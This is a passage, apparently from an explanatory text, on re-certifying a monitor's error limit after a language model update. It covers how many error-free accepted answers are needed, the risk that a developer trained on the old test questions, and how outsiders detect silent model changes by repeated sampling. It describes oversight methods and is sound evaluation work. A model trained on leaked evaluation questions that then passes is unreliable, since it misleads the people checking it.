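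| Errors among all 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 60 (6%) |

The update removed 40% of the errors, but the error rate among accepted answers tripled, so the claim that it is below 2% is now false. The user can still use the old questions, since their answers are known, to run the new model, mark its responses, refit the monitor and choose a new threshold. To certify the 2% limit again, the user then needs 149 accepted answers from the new model without an error, on questions not used in the refitting. If the developer has since trained on the old questions, the results will look too good, so the user needs some questions that have never been public.

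A company may also change a model without announcing it, so outsiders have to check for themselves. If an update changes the answers to 5% of questions, a random set of 59 questions has a 95% chance of including at least one whose answer changed. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, one different answer proves the model changed. Most language models' answers vary between tries, so outsiders have to ask each question several times before and after a suspected update and compare how often each answer appears.
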